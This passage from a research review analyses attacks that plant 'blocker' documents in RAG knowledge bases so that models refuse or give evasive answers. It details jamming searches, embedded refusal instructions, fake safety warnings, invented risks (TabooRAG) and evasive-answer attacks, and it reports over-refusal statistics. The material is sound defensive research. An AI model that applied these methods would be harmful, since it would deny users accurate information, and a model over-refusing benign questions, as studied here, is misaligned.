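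Other methods may depend less on exact wording. Hu and colleagues found that rewording the question cut the success of earlier wrong-answer attacks by 40–50%, but Confundo's by only 7%. They had trained Confundo to write passages that worked for several versions of each question. This suggests that an attacker sometimes needs to know only the subject of a question. But the comparison covers only wrong-answer attacks, and a passage that asserts a fact may well be less sensitive to rewording than one that has to cause a refusal.

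Shafran and colleagues defend their assumption with cases in which users don't choose the wording of their questions. Some organisations use RAG to fill in standard questionnaires, and some systems have a fixed set of questions built in because their designers found that these gave good results. Compliance checks fit this description, since a reviewer may put the same list of questions to every supplier's documents. A button on the island council's site that always sends "What time does the last ferry leave today?" would fit too, and an attacker would only need to see it once to learn the question. If there are only a few possible wordings, the attacker can prepare a document for each.

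Questions typed into an open chat box are much less predictable. One visitor asks about the last ferry, another asks how late they can stay on the island, and a third types "and on Saturdays?" after a question about Fridays. Popular web searches are in between, because many people type the same few words.

The assumption matters more to some attackers than to others. Someone spreading a falsehood can benefit each time a reader happens to use the expected wording, but someone hiding a fact has to block every question that would reveal it. A person with a criminal record gains little from blocking one phrasing of "Has this person ever been convicted?" if the employer tries another and gets the answer. Legal and compliance reviews favor attackers who want to hide facts, because the motive is strong and the questions are easy to predict.

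### Is a refusal stealthier than a falsehood?

Shafran and colleagues argue that preventing an answer is stealthier than supplying a wrong one, because language models often fail to answer anyway and a refusal contains no claim to fact-check. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues argue that users will tend to blame soft failures on gaps in the collection, but they describe outright refusals as conspicuous and easy to detect.

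Refusals are common on the benchmarks. Before any attack, Suo and colleagues' system left 43% of HotpotQA questions unanswered and failed on 457 of 3,452 Natural Questions (13.2%) and 910 of 6,980 MS-MARCO questions (13.0%). Blocking ten more of the Natural Questions would raise the rate there from 13.2% to 13.5%, which nobody would notice. But a benchmark asks each question once, while real users ask the same questions repeatedly. If forty people ask about the last ferry every Saturday and the system has always told them, forty refusals on the same day are strange, however often it fails on other subjects.

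The point about fact-checking is only partly right, because an operator can check a stated reason for refusing against the pages that the retriever returned. Those pages will include the timetable, with a suspicious page beside it. Most users won't check them, and many can't, so the point is stronger for users than for operators.

The claim that people blame gaps in the collection seems to rest on plausibility rather than evidence from users. The Wikipedia incident offers some support. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), the agent's own blog post, reports that the stoppage looked the same from outside as a timeout or a bug. The logs recorded usage policy violations, which led the operator to suspect the agent's task instead of the page it was reading, and finding the cause took twelve hours. However, this is a single account, and the failure was noticeable enough for someone to spend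 those hours looking.

An unexplained refusal can hide an attack, but the user still knows that no answer came. A user who gets a plausible falsehood may not know that anything went wrong. If the system wrongly says that the last boat leaves at 18:00, a visitor who takes an earlier one has no reason to complain. Hu and colleagues note that people trust RAG systems more because their answers come with sources, which makes them even less likely to check.

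Operators can also count refusals. Frichette recommends an alert for sudden increases, which is easy to set up when the software receives a code marking each refusal, as it did with Claude's test string. A RAG system may return no such code when it responds that its documents lack the information, so the operator has to classify the responses first. Blocking a single question would also barely raise the count. Operators have no comparable count of wrong answers, because they would need to know the right ones.

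Users discover some falsehoods when they act on them. A visitor wrongly told that the last boat leaves at 23:00 will find out when no boat comes, and will probably report the error. Shafran and colleagues' claim is therefore too general. Blocking one rarely asked question in a system that often fails is likely to be harder to notice than planting a falsehood of this kind. But if the question is popular, blocking it is likely to be easier to notice than changing its answer to something believable and harmless-looking.

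### Which does more harm?

For a user who acts on the output, a false answer is usually worse than a refusal. A visitor wrongly told that the last ferry leaves at 18:00 loses an evening on the island, and one wrongly told 23:00 misses the ferry and spends the night there. A visitor who gets no answer knows they still need the information and can read the timetable or phone the harbour in a few minutes.

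A user who gets a refusal can look elsewhere only if there is another source and time to check it. If the harbour office has closed and the boat leaves in ten minutes, a refusal can make someone miss the boat, just as a wrong departure time can.

A user may take a missing answer as evidence that there is nothing to find. For example, a compliance reviewer may read "no information found" as a clean result and pass a supplier whose files record safety violations. This is perhaps the most harmful use of a blocker document, because the reviewer has no particular claim to doubt and no obvious reason to look further.

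Software can make the same mistake. A malware scanner that treats a refusal as "nothing found" lets the file through. If the scanner instead holds the file until a person has looked at it, the attacker only causes a delay, which is enough if the goal was to hold up the work.

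## Refusals caused by one blocker document

Most of the evidence on blocker documents comes from the jamming study, which Shafran and colleagues first posted in 2024 and presented at USENIX Security in August 2025. In the study, the attacker adds only one document per targeted question.

### Three reasons for not answering

Each blocker aims at one of three kinds of refusal.

In a lack-of-information refusal, the system responds that its documents don't contain the answer. The study's system prompt already told the model to respond this way when the documents didn't provide enough information, so the blocker only has to trigger the same response when the other documents do.

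In a safety refusal, the system declines to answer because the answer might encourage harm. Safety-trained models learn to refuse dangerous requests, but the same refusal would be odd for a harmless question, such as one about ferries.

The remaining kind is a refusal to mislead, in which the system declines because answering would pass on false information. A model might do this if the documents in its prompt looked unreliable.

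The target refusal only guides the making of the document, since any failure to answer counts as a success.

### Three ways to make a blocker

Every blocker in the study begins with a copy of the target question, as in black-box PoisonedRAG. That copy was enough to get the blocker retrieved over 97% of the time. The blocker was the top-ranked document 82% of the time on Natural Questions and half the time on MS-MARCO. The retriever never returned a blocker for any sampled question other than its target.

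The methods differ in the text they place after the question. The simplest method adds an instruction to disregard the other documents and give the target refusal. This instruction takes almost no effort to write, but it works only on models that follow instructions in retrieved text.

Another method is to have a language model write the text. The retargeted version of PoisonedRAG does this, giving GPT-4 Turbo up to ten attempts at each passage. Most of these passages contained claims but no commands.

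Shafran and colleagues also considered handwritten blockers, which Xue and colleagues had proposed in an earlier attack called BadRAG. Such a document might claim that all the retrieved material is private. This approach was completely ineffective when the prompt contained only one handwritten blocker.

The study's main contribution is a black-box search that improves a blocker by trial and error. It starts with 50 exclamation marks after the question. In each round, it picks one of the 50 positions at random and tries 32 replacement tokens there (a token is a word or part of a word). The attacker puts each version into the knowledge base, asks the target question and records the response. An embedding model of the attacker's own, which need not match the system's, then scores how close each response is to the target refusal. The version with the best score goes into the next round:

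next version = the C_b that maximises sim(E(A_b), E(R)), for b = 0, 1, ..., 32

C_0 is the current version, and C_1 to C_32 are the altered ones. A_b is the system's response when C_b is in the knowledge base, R is the target refusal, E is the attacker's embedding model, and sim is cosine similarity. If none of the altered versions improves on C_0, the attacker keeps C_0.

Suppose that every version of a blocker for the ferry question at first gets the response that the last boat leaves at 21:30. Then one replacement makes the model add that this time may be out of date. This response still answers the question but is slightly closer to a refusal, so the search keeps that version. Later rounds build on it until the model stops giving a time. A test that only checked for a refusal would have scored the two responses the same, so it could not have guided the search towards the better version.

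The search stops after 1,000 rounds, after 100 rounds without a change, or as soon as a response contains "I don't know". It took 160 rounds on average, or roughly 5,000 questions to the target system for each blocker.

The search left 78% of the 50 initial exclamation marks unchanged, so a typical blocker consists of a question, about eleven chosen tokens and the remaining exclamation marks. Starting with only ten tokens worked about as well. The resulting text is gibberish, which makes it easy to filter out.

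A small test by Shafran and colleagues gives no sign that seeing inside the model helps an attacker much. They used a genetic algorithm from AutoDAN, a method for getting models to break their safety rules. One version used response similarity to guide its search, and the other used the model's internal probabilities, which a black-box attacker can't see. With the question at the front of the document, the similarity version jammed 35% to 50% of questions and the version using internal probabilities jammed 35% to 55%. Their own search jammed 30% to 45%. The comparison used only 20 questions, so each one accounts for five percentage points.

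### How often the blockers worked

The main experiment used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and two open embedding models, GTR-base and Contriever. The generators were six open models: Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Vicuna (7 and 13 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). The retriever returned five documents per question. Combining the datasets, embedding models and generators with three target refusals gave 72 settings.

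The search jammed between 28% and 73% of questions, with an average of about 50% over all 72 settings. Most of the variation came from the generator. Llama 2 7B was the easiest to jam, at 65% on average, and Mistral 7B was the hardest, at 36%. Shafran and colleagues link such differences partly to safety training.

The two ends of the range are closer than they look, because the percentages cover only questions that the clean system could answer. The 73% comes from Llama 3.1 on Natural Questions with Contriever, where the clean system answered 49 of the 100 questions and the blockers jammed about 36 of those. The 28% comes from Mistral on MS-MARCO with GTR-base, where the clean system answered 89 questions and the blockers jammed about 25.

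How the methods compare depends on the target refusal. These are average success rates with Contriever, over both benchmarks and all six models:

| Target refusal | Embedded instruction | Text by another model | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of information | 76% | 35% | 52% |
| Safety | 50% | 20% | 53% |
| Refusal to mislead | 38% | 22% | 49% |

The embedded instruction was easily the best method for producing a lack-of-information refusal, and it needed no access to the target system. It was much less reliable for the other two types of refusal. In an extreme case, Mistral with Contriever followed the instruction on 82% of Natural Questions queries when the target was a lack-of-information refusal, but on only 21% and 23% for the other two. The models were apparently more likely to follow an instruction to say they didn't know than one to call a harmless question dangerous.

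The search did about equally well with all three targets. One reason may be that it stops when "I don't know" appears, whatever the target. A search aimed at a safety refusal can therefore end with a lack-of-information refusal, so the success rates don't measure how often the system gave the reason the attacker wanted.

Blocker documents written by GPT-4 Turbo did worse than those found by the search in all 72 settings. The comparison is uneven, because the search used feedback from the target system thousands of times and GPT-4 Turbo had none. For an attacker who can't query the system, the embedded instruction was the strongest of the three methods, at least against models with no defence against injected commands.

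### How to tell that a system has refused

The success rates depend on how accurately GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each response answered its question. Its instructions were to accept answers even if they were wrong or included doubts or caveats, and to reject a response only if it avoided answering.

GPT-4 Turbo made two kinds of mistake as a judge, and they have different effects. When asked for the greatest English composer of the baroque period, one system named Johann Sebastian Bach, who was German. A human judge counted this as a wrong answer, but GPT-4 Turbo counted it as no answer. If it makes this mistake with a poisoned system's response, it records a refusal that didn't happen and overstates the attack's success.

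In the opposite case, a system was asked who sang a particular song. It replied that it didn't know, then named two singers who had performed it. The human counted this as a refusal, but GPT-4 Turbo classified it as an answer. The additional search for "I don't know" catches errors like this one but not the Bach error, so the remaining mistakes may slightly inflate the jamming rate. The effect is probably small compared with the differences between models, since GPT-4 Turbo's labels usually matched the human checks.

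Similarity scores could not replace this judgment, because many refusals, like the one about *Goliath*, were still similar to the clean answer. A response's similarity to the target refusal was negatively correlated with its similarity to the clean answer (−0.61 on Natural Questions and −0.58 on MS-MARCO), but the scores of jammed and unjammed responses overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them.

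The search can use the same kind of score because it only compares 33 responses to one question, to see which is nearest to a refusal. All 33 are about the same subject, so the subject affects their scores about equally. Judging success requires a cut-off that works for every question, but a score of 0.5 may indicate a refusal for one question and an answer for another.

A yes-or-no judgment also hides the difference between a plain refusal and an evasive response. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, who study soft failures, reran the jamming attack with GTR-base and counted the two separately. On Natural Questions, they got these results:

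| Model | Explicit refusals | Evasive responses | Total | Shafran and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 39% | 72% | 60–72% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13% | 39% | 51% | 53–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 34% | 39% | 32–44% |

The totals are close to the original rates, which is good evidence that the original results didn't depend on one team's code or one judge. The split suggests that most jammed responses are evasive rather than explicit refusals, but Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues had adapted the attacks in their comparison to produce evasive responses, so they probably found more of them than the original attack would have caused. On HotpotQA, however, explicit refusals were the majority for all three models.

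### Ruling out displacement

A blocker takes one of the five places in the prompt, displacing a clean document. If the displaced document held the answer, the system might fail for that reason alone, and any irrelevant document would jam it just as well.

Shafran and colleagues tested this by leaving the blocker out and retrieving only four documents. The generator then had the same clean documents that it would have had beside a blocker. They counted the questions that the system answered with five documents but not with four. They also tried three documents that take up a place without any optimised text: the question alone, the question with 50 exclamation marks, and the question with 50 random tokens. The results below are for Natural Questions with GTR-base, with lack of information as the target refusal:

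| What the prompt contained | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clean documents, no blocker | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Four clean documents and the question alone | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Four clean documents, the question and exclamation marks | 22% | 0% | 10% |
| Four clean documents, the question and random tokens | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Four clean documents and an optimised blocker | 66% | 39% | 47% |

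Losing one of the five documents explains very little of the effect, and none of it on Vicuna, where the system answered every question just as well with four. The tokens that the search chose caused most of the refusals on all three models. However, Llama 2 7B lost a fifth of its answers when the added page was only a copy of the question, so it was rather easy to make this model refuse.

### Blockers on other models

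A blocker that worked on one model seldom worked on another. Shafran and colleagues tested the blockers they had optimised for each of the six models on the other five, keeping the documents and retriever the same. They counted only questions that both models had answered before the attack. Success rates ranged from 0% to 19%, and every rate above 16% was against Llama 3.1 8B.

Even these low figures may overstate how well the blockers transfer. On Llama 2 7B, the transferred blockers jammed between 1% and 16% of questions, whereas the bare copy of the question jammed 17% to 20%, depending on the target. On Mistral, the transferred blockers jammed at most 8%, and the bare copy jammed 7% to 10%. The experiments used different numbers of questions, so small differences mean little. But for these two models, there is no sign that the optimised tokens had any effect once the blocker was moved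 to a different generator.

The same blockers did no better on eight larger or proprietary models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The highest rate was 13%, against GPT-4o mini. Shafran and colleagues contrast this with attacks that make models break their safety rules, which often transfer between models. In those attacks, the attacker usually writes most of the prompt, whereas a blocker is one document among five and the attacker controls neither the question nor the system prompt. Shafran and colleagues suggest optimising a blocker against several models at once might help it transfer, but they didn't test this.

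An attacker with access to a larger model can run the search against it directly, so poor transfer doesn't make the model immune. Shafran and colleagues tried this on three models, using ten questions that the clean system could answer. They jammed three questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. These tests show that the search can work on such models, but they are far too small to rank them, since two more successes would have put GPT-4o level with the others. The search also stopped sooner than usual, after 50 rounds without a change instead of 100.

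All of these models are now old. Li and colleagues ran the search against nine newer models, eight of them from 2025 or 2026. They optimised the blockers directly against each target model and averaged five runs, because the random search's results varied noticeably. On most of those eight models, the blockers jammed between 15% and 32% of questions before any documents were filtered. The exceptions were Ministral 3 8B, at 46% to 49%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on HotpotQA, at 40%. GPT-5.2 was among the more resistant models, at 20% to 25%.

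The newer models are probably harder to jam, but part of the drop may come from differences between the two experiments, possibly including a weaker copy of the attack. Li and colleagues' version jammed 64% of Natural Questions queries on Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, in line with the original results for Llama 3.1 8B. On MS-MARCO, however, it jammed only 30% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 50% to 54% for Llama 3.1 8B in the original study with the same retriever.

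With GPT-5.2 as the generator, the blocker reached the prompt for 90% to 98% of questions, but the model usually answered anyway, so retrieval wasn't the obstacle. Li and colleagues aimed only at safety refusals because these had the highest average success in the original study. The average success rate in that study was about one percentage point higher for safety refusals than for refusals citing a lack of information, and nobody has shown that the same order holds for newer models.

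## Refusals caused by the model's own safety training

Retrieved documents can make a harmless question look dangerous to a safety-trained model, because the model uses its whole prompt to decide whether a request is harmful. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

Safety training can cause a model to refuse benign questions even when nobody is attacking the system. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) paired benign questions about medicine, chemistry, law and other subjects with three, five or seven passages, many of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the benign questions, while Qwen1.5 7B refused only 4.7%. Refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful passages, and a single harmful passage between two benign ones roughly doubled the refusal rate. Both models are small and old. The questions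 were also safe counterparts of harmful ones, so they were probably closer to what a model would refuse than ordinary questions are.

Three attacks cause such refusals on purpose. They differ in how openly the blocker document tells the model what to do.

### A harmful request in the context

MutedRAG, which Suo and colleagues introduced in 2025, places an openly harmful request in the blocker. In the black-box version, the document starts with a copy of the target question, followed by text that redirects the model to the harmful request. The attacker picks this request at random from JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful behaviours that a safety-trained model should refuse to assist with. If the model responds to this request instead of the original question, it refuses, and a visitor who only asked about the last ferry gets the refusal.

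Without the redirection, the model could ignore the harmful request and answer from the timetable. MutedRAG is still an indirect prompt injection because the model has to follow an instruction in a retrieved document before its safety training can produce the refusal.

Suo and colleagues tested one document per question on eight models, with these success rates:

| Model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
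|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 97% | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 13B | 91% | 63% | 65% |
| Vicuna 7B | 95% | 48% | 45% |
| Vicuna 13B | 93% | 41% | 43% |
| Vicuna 33B | 65% | 32% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 69% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 25% | 25% |
| Gemini | 91% | 52% | 48% |

Retrieval doesn't explain GPT-4's low rate on Natural Questions, because GPT-4 failed to answer only 27% of the time even when the blocker reached the prompt. Suo and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 and Gemini are influenced more by the user's question than by the injected text. This explanation fits GPT-4 better than Gemini, which did no better than Llama 2 13B on HotpotQA, and it doesn't explain why Vicuna 33B was about as resistant as GPT-4.

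The rates on HotpotQA may be high because its questions draw on two articles, and the clean documents often give the model less of an answer to counter the blocker. Suo and colleagues also counted "I don't know" as a successful attack, so the table doesn't show how often safety training caused the failure.

When Li and colleagues ran MutedRAG in 2026, it still blocked 68% to 75% of questions on Llama 3 8B, but only 2% to 23% on eight newer models. On GPT-5.2, it blocked 5.6% of questions from Natural Questions, 2.0% from MS-MARCO and 4.6% from HotpotQA. The retriever returned the blocker for 94% of the Natural Questions queries, so the model usually received the blocker and answered anyway. Li and colleagues attribute the lower rates to training that teaches newer models to separate the user's instructions from instructions in third-party text.

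### A refusal instruction presented as a safety warning

That explanation can't be complete, because another attack that depends on an instruction still works on GPT-5.2. Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) included this attack, which they call "white DoS", as a denial-of-service task in *SafeRAG*, a Chinese-language benchmark of RAG security. The attack document repeats the question and contains a warning that the retrieved evidence is badly distorted, along with an instruction to refuse for safety's sake. They reasoned that filters and models tend to discard a bare refusal as unhelpful but prioritize a warning that seems well meant.

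The experiment used 100 questions about news articles from August and September 2024. The system retrieved two documents per question by default, and half of the retrieved text was poisoned. The attack succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-4, 83% on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek, and 72% on GPT-4o. It never succeeded on two smaller models, Baichuan 13B and ChatGLM 6B.

Liang and colleagues conclude that lighter models were safer, perhaps because stronger models are more sensitive to such attacks. The lighter models may also have been worse at following the instruction, which would protect them without making them better at judging evidence. ChatGLM's answers weren't especially useful. Liang and colleagues scored how well an evaluator could sort true statements from false ones using only the system's response, and ChatGLM scored 0.51 out of 1, barely above GPT-4's 0.48.

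In Li and colleagues' tests, the same attack blocked 87.7% of HotpotQA questions on GPT-5.2, but only 25.0% of Natural Questions and 8.5% of MS-MARCO questions. Most of this difference came from retrieval. The retriever returned the attacker's document for every HotpotQA question, but for only 36% of the Natural Questions and 16% of the MS-MARCO questions. When GPT-5.2 received the document, it failed to answer about 69% of the Natural Questions and 52% of the MS-MARCO questions.

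GPT-5.2 ignored almost every MutedRAG document but followed most of the safety warnings it received. A likely reason is that MutedRAG's harmful request has nothing to do with the user's question, so a model can easily recognise that it doesn't belong. A warning about unreliable evidence does concern the question, and a careful assistant might reasonably take it into account.

### An invented risk

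TabooRAG, Li and colleagues' own attack, uses a document that attaches a made-up risk to the subject of the question, so that answering seems harmful. The document gives the model no instruction. For the ferry question, it might imitate an official notice, describing a threat to evening passengers and presenting departure times as sensitive. The correct timetable is still in the prompt, but a model that accepts the notice as true may withhold the time.

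The invented risks are of three kinds: physical harm, social bias, and compliance issues such as privacy and legal liability. The attacker's language model revises each document until the document ranks in the top three in the surrogate test and makes the surrogate model refuse.

The attacker also keeps a library of approaches that worked on the surrogate and consults it for similar questions. Without the library, the success rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 76.3% to 46.3% on Natural Questions.

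Li and colleagues tested nine models on three benchmarks, with 200 questions from each and one document per question. They used GPT-5.2 to write the documents and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the surrogate model. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the attack succeeded on 76.3% of Natural Questions, 68.5% of MS-MARCO questions and 94.5% of HotpotQA questions. Across all 27 combinations of model and benchmark, the success rate averaged 66.2%, with a low of 46%.

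The published percentages imply that GPT-5.2 could answer only 65 of the 200 HotpotQA questions before the attack, so 94.5% is about 61 questions. There were 108 answerable questions for Natural Questions and 153 for MS-MARCO.

Few of the questions were about sensitive subjects. GPT-5.2 classified 508 of the 600 as far from any risk, including 193 of the 200 from HotpotQA, the benchmark on which it was easiest to block. MS-MARCO had the most questions near a risk, mainly because it contains many searches about health. An attacker evidently doesn't need a question that is already close to what the model would refuse.

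Li and colleagues then screened new documents with Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that detects injected instructions. TabooRAG's average success rate fell only to 62.1%, while the best rival in each of the 27 combinations averaged 37.1%. The safety-warning attack almost stopped working and never succeeded against GPT-5.2 on two of the benchmarks. TabooRAG has an advantage in this test because it doesn't use instructions. Before filtering, it had the highest success rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, but the safety-warning attack beat it on HotpotQA for eight of the nine models.

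GPT-5.2 wrote the attack documents in these experiments, judged the responses and was also one of the targets. Its judgments seem reliable. Human reviewers checked 17,300 responses and found that it had misclassified 0.8% of answers as refusals and missed 0.4% of refusals.

GPT-5.2's role as the writer is more of a concern. When Qwen3-32B wrote the documents instead, the success rates on GPT-5.2 fell to 60.2% for Natural Questions, 56.2% for MS-MARCO and 69.2% for HotpotQA. Qwen3-32B is a weaker writer, but on Natural Questions its documents did better than GPT-5.2's against four of the other eight models. GPT-5.2 may therefore be unusually susceptible to documents it wrote. The rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 fell by slightly more, so the evidence is mixed, but the headline figures for GPT-5.2 probably overstate the threat from documents that other models write.

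### Do models share the same weakness?

Li and colleagues attribute TabooRAG's success to what they call alignment homogeneity. Different developers train their models to avoid much the same risks, such as physical harm and breaches of privacy, and to refuse on similar grounds. If so, a document that leads one model to treat a question as risky should have the same effect on others. That would explain why an attacker can use a surrogate model to prepare an attack on an unknown target.

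The transfer results fit this prediction. Documents written by GPT-5.2 and tested on the small model Llama 3 8B blocked answers to 83.3% of Natural Questions queries on GPT-5.2, compared with 77.6% on Llama 3 8B. Across all 72 pairings of a surrogate with a different target, success rates ranged from 42% to 85%. The gibberish blockers from the jamming study rarely exceeded 16% on a model they weren't made for. When Qwen3-32B wrote the documents and they were tested on Llama 3 8B, they succeeded against GPT-5.2 62.0% of the time, which is still high for an attack that never queries its target.

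Li and colleagues also found that the same documents tended to succeed or fail across models. They analyzed 330 cases in which the retriever had returned the blocker, adjusting for differences in the models' average success rates. One shared pattern accounted for 37% of the remaining variation, and all nine models contributed to it in the same direction. They also used each document's results on other model families to predict whether it would block a given model. When they compared a document that blocked the model with one that did not, the predictions ranked the two correctly about 80% of the time, against 50% by chance.

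This kind of overlap could have other causes, though. Some documents are more convincing than others, and some questions have weaker evidence in the clean documents. Either difference would make results agree across models even if the models had quite different rules for refusing.

Models may also just rely on a plausible document, as a RAG system is designed to do. If an official-looking page describes a subject as dangerous, relying on it isn't obviously a fault in safety training. Wrong-answer attacks show that an attack document can work on many models without exploiting refusals. In Li and colleagues' tests, the original PoisonedRAG attack, with five documents per question, produced the chosen wrong answer for 49% to 59% of MS-MARCO questions on each of the nine models.

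The best evidence that safety training contributes to the refusals comes from a test in which Li and colleagues added every passage labelled as relevant to the question, so that the answer was in plain view. The version of PoisonedRAG that aims for refusals blocked only 3.7% of Natural Questions on GPT-5.2, but TabooRAG still blocked 77.8%. Trust alone can't easily explain this result. For example, a timetable refutes a page that says the ferry time is unavailable, but not one that says the time is dangerous to reveal. The model can accept both the timetable and the warning as true, and it then needs some rule about risk to decide against answering.

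Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues measured a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes requests a model refuses from those it accepts. On five open models, TabooRAG's documents consistently moved this activity towards refusal, while the other attacks had less effect on the more capable models. But the documents also contain a lot of language about danger, so the measurement may partly reflect their subject. It also didn't include GPT-5.2, whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

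Several other tests are less informative than they look:

- Many blocked responses were just "I don't know", the reply that the system prompt prescribed for missing answers. Li and colleagues deleted that instruction and reran 212 such cases, and 206 became explicit refusals. They take this as a sign of safety refusals in disguise. However, their general definition of a refusal includes any statement that the model is unable to answer, so if they applied it here, some of the 206 may have had nothing to do with safety.
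- A system prompt that stressed safety raised TabooRAG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 62% to 81%, and also raised it clearly on two other models. It lowered the rate on four models and barely changed it on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. If safety rules were the whole explanation, a more consistent increase would be expected.
- Removing credible details, such as dates and named events, cut the success rate on GPT-5.2 from 75.0% to 11.1%. This seems to support the explanation based on trust, but Li and colleagues ran the test behind a filter for implausible documents, and only 14.8% of the altered documents passed it. About three-quarters of those that passed still worked, nearly the same proportion as for the full documents.

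Both explanations are probably partly right, in that the model has to treat the invented risk as real before its safety training makes it refuse. A direct test would give the same documents to two versions of one model, one with safety training and one without. Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

Studies of over-refusal give mixed evidence on whether models share refusal criteria. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that all the models it compared refused more often on sensitive topics, but differed in how often and how bluntly they refused. OpenAI's o3 gave more flat refusals, while Claude models tended to explain why they refused.

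Refusal rates can differ extremely between models. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of all prompts and 91.7% of the benign ones. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused under 1% of all prompts. With differences this large, the models are very unlikely to have the same threshold for refusing, even if they recognise the same subjects as risky.

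TabooRAG may work even if models have different refusal thresholds, because an attacker can invent a risk serious enough to cross most of them. *RefusalBench* offers some indirect support, since Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7% under one of the alternative framings of the benchmark's prompts. The surrounding text can evidently make even a permissive model refuse.

Some refusals come from a provider's separate filter rather than the model's training. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that older over-refusal tests have become too easy for the recent models it examined. On a harder set, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Shafran and colleagues encountered a similar filter in 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where *Sex and the City*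 takes place because the question had triggered a check for sexual content. A blocker that relies on triggering such a filter might not transfer to a system that uses the same model without it.

### Are safer models easier to jam?

Shafran and colleagues argue that safer models are easier to jam, because a model that more readily refuses to produce harmful output should be easier to mislead into treating an answer as harmful. They compared their jamming results with scores from DecodingTrust, a benchmark that rates models on toxicity, privacy and other aspects of trustworthiness. Llama 2 7B had the best overall score and the least toxic output, and was the easiest to jam. Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B had similar toxicity scores and were about equally hard to jam.

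The comparison covers only these three models, so the apparent trend depends entirely on Llama 2 7B, which differs from the other two in more than its safety training. The Mistral scores came from a different fine-tune, Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, and fine-tuning can change when a model refuses. Shafran and colleagues left out the 13-billion-parameter models because DecodingTrust had tested compressed versions of them.

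The experiments showed no consistent relationship between how easily a model was jammed and its ratings on other safety benchmarks. SALAD-Bench rated the Llama 2 models safest and Llama 3 next, which is roughly the order of how easily they were jammed, but SafetyBench sometimes rated Llama 2 7B less safe than Vicuna.

If safety training were the main cause, blockers aimed at safety refusals should have worked especially well on Llama 2 7B. They jammed 67% of questions on average, compared with 61% for blockers aimed at refusals that cite a lack of information. On Mistral 7B, the figures were 36% and 40%. These differences are in the expected direction but small.

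Models from families that seldom over-refuse can still be easy to block. Qwen1.5 7B refused few benign questions in Maskey and colleagues' tests, yet TabooRAG blocked 46% to 80% of questions on three newer Qwen models. DeepSeek R1 refused none of the biology prompts in *RefusalBench*, but TabooRAG blocked 81% of Natural Questions on DeepSeek-V3.2. These comparisons are only suggestive because they involve different models within each family, but they give some reason to doubt that a low refusal rate on direct questions protects a model from an invented risk in its documents.

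"Safer" can mean different things. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests may make it easier to jam, but training it to ignore instructions in retrieved text makes attacks like MutedRAG less effective. A single safety score can combine both effects, so a better comparison would measure over-refusal, resistance to injected instructions and jamming separately on the same current models. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, among the newest models in Li and colleagues' study, are no longer the latest from their developers. MutedRAG's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 79% on GPT-4 to under 5% on GPT-5.2, so TabooRAG's rates may not last either.

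## Service degraded without a refusal: evasive answers and inflated cost

A RAG system can respond to every question and still fail its users or its operator. In a soft failure, users get a response that doesn't answer their question. In an inference cost attack, the model generates far more tokens than it needs to answer the question, even if its final answer is correct.

### Responses without a conclusion

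Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues presented DEJA, an attack that causes soft failures, at the ACL conference in July 2026. They define a soft failure as a response that is fluent and engages with the topic but avoids any conclusion. If a user asks about the last ferry, an affected system might describe the island's evening service, mention that published times differ between sources, and suggest phoning the harbour office.

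The attack exploits the normally useful tendency of safety-trained models to hedge when sources seem to disagree, since choosing one could mean repeating a falsehood. The attacker's document gives the model a reason for doubt. It may claim that authorities disagree, that the matter is open to interpretation, that some procedure restricts the information, that there are hidden complications, that records are incomplete, or that details about the user are missing. A language model picks whichever of these six pretexts suits the question.

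The document starts with the target question, followed by a passage full of relevant vocabulary that helps retrieval and introduces the doubt. The rest of the document develops that doubt. When Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues removed the middle passage in a test on HotpotQA with Llama 2 7B, soft failures fell from 81% to 71% of questions and refusals rose from 13% to 24%. They think an abrupt turn from the question to evasive material makes the model refuse.

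### The Answer Utility Score

Evasiveness varies by degree more than refusal does, so Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate each response from 1.0 to 5.0 on a scale they call the Answer Utility Score. The rating depends on whether the response resolves the question, how specific its facts are, and how much of it is useful information rather than padding.

| Score | Kind of response |
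|---|---|
| 5.0 | A concise, specific and definite answer |
| 4.0–4.9 | An effective answer with a little unnecessary material |
| 3.6–3.9 | Relevant background, but imprecise or missing critical details |
| 2.0–3.5 | Soft failure |
| 1.0–1.9 | A refusal, or a statement that there is not enough information |

An attacker who simply pushed the score down would end up with refusals. DEJA instead aims for 3.0, inside the soft-failure band, and ranks candidate documents by a fitness value:

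fitness = 1 / (D + 0.01)

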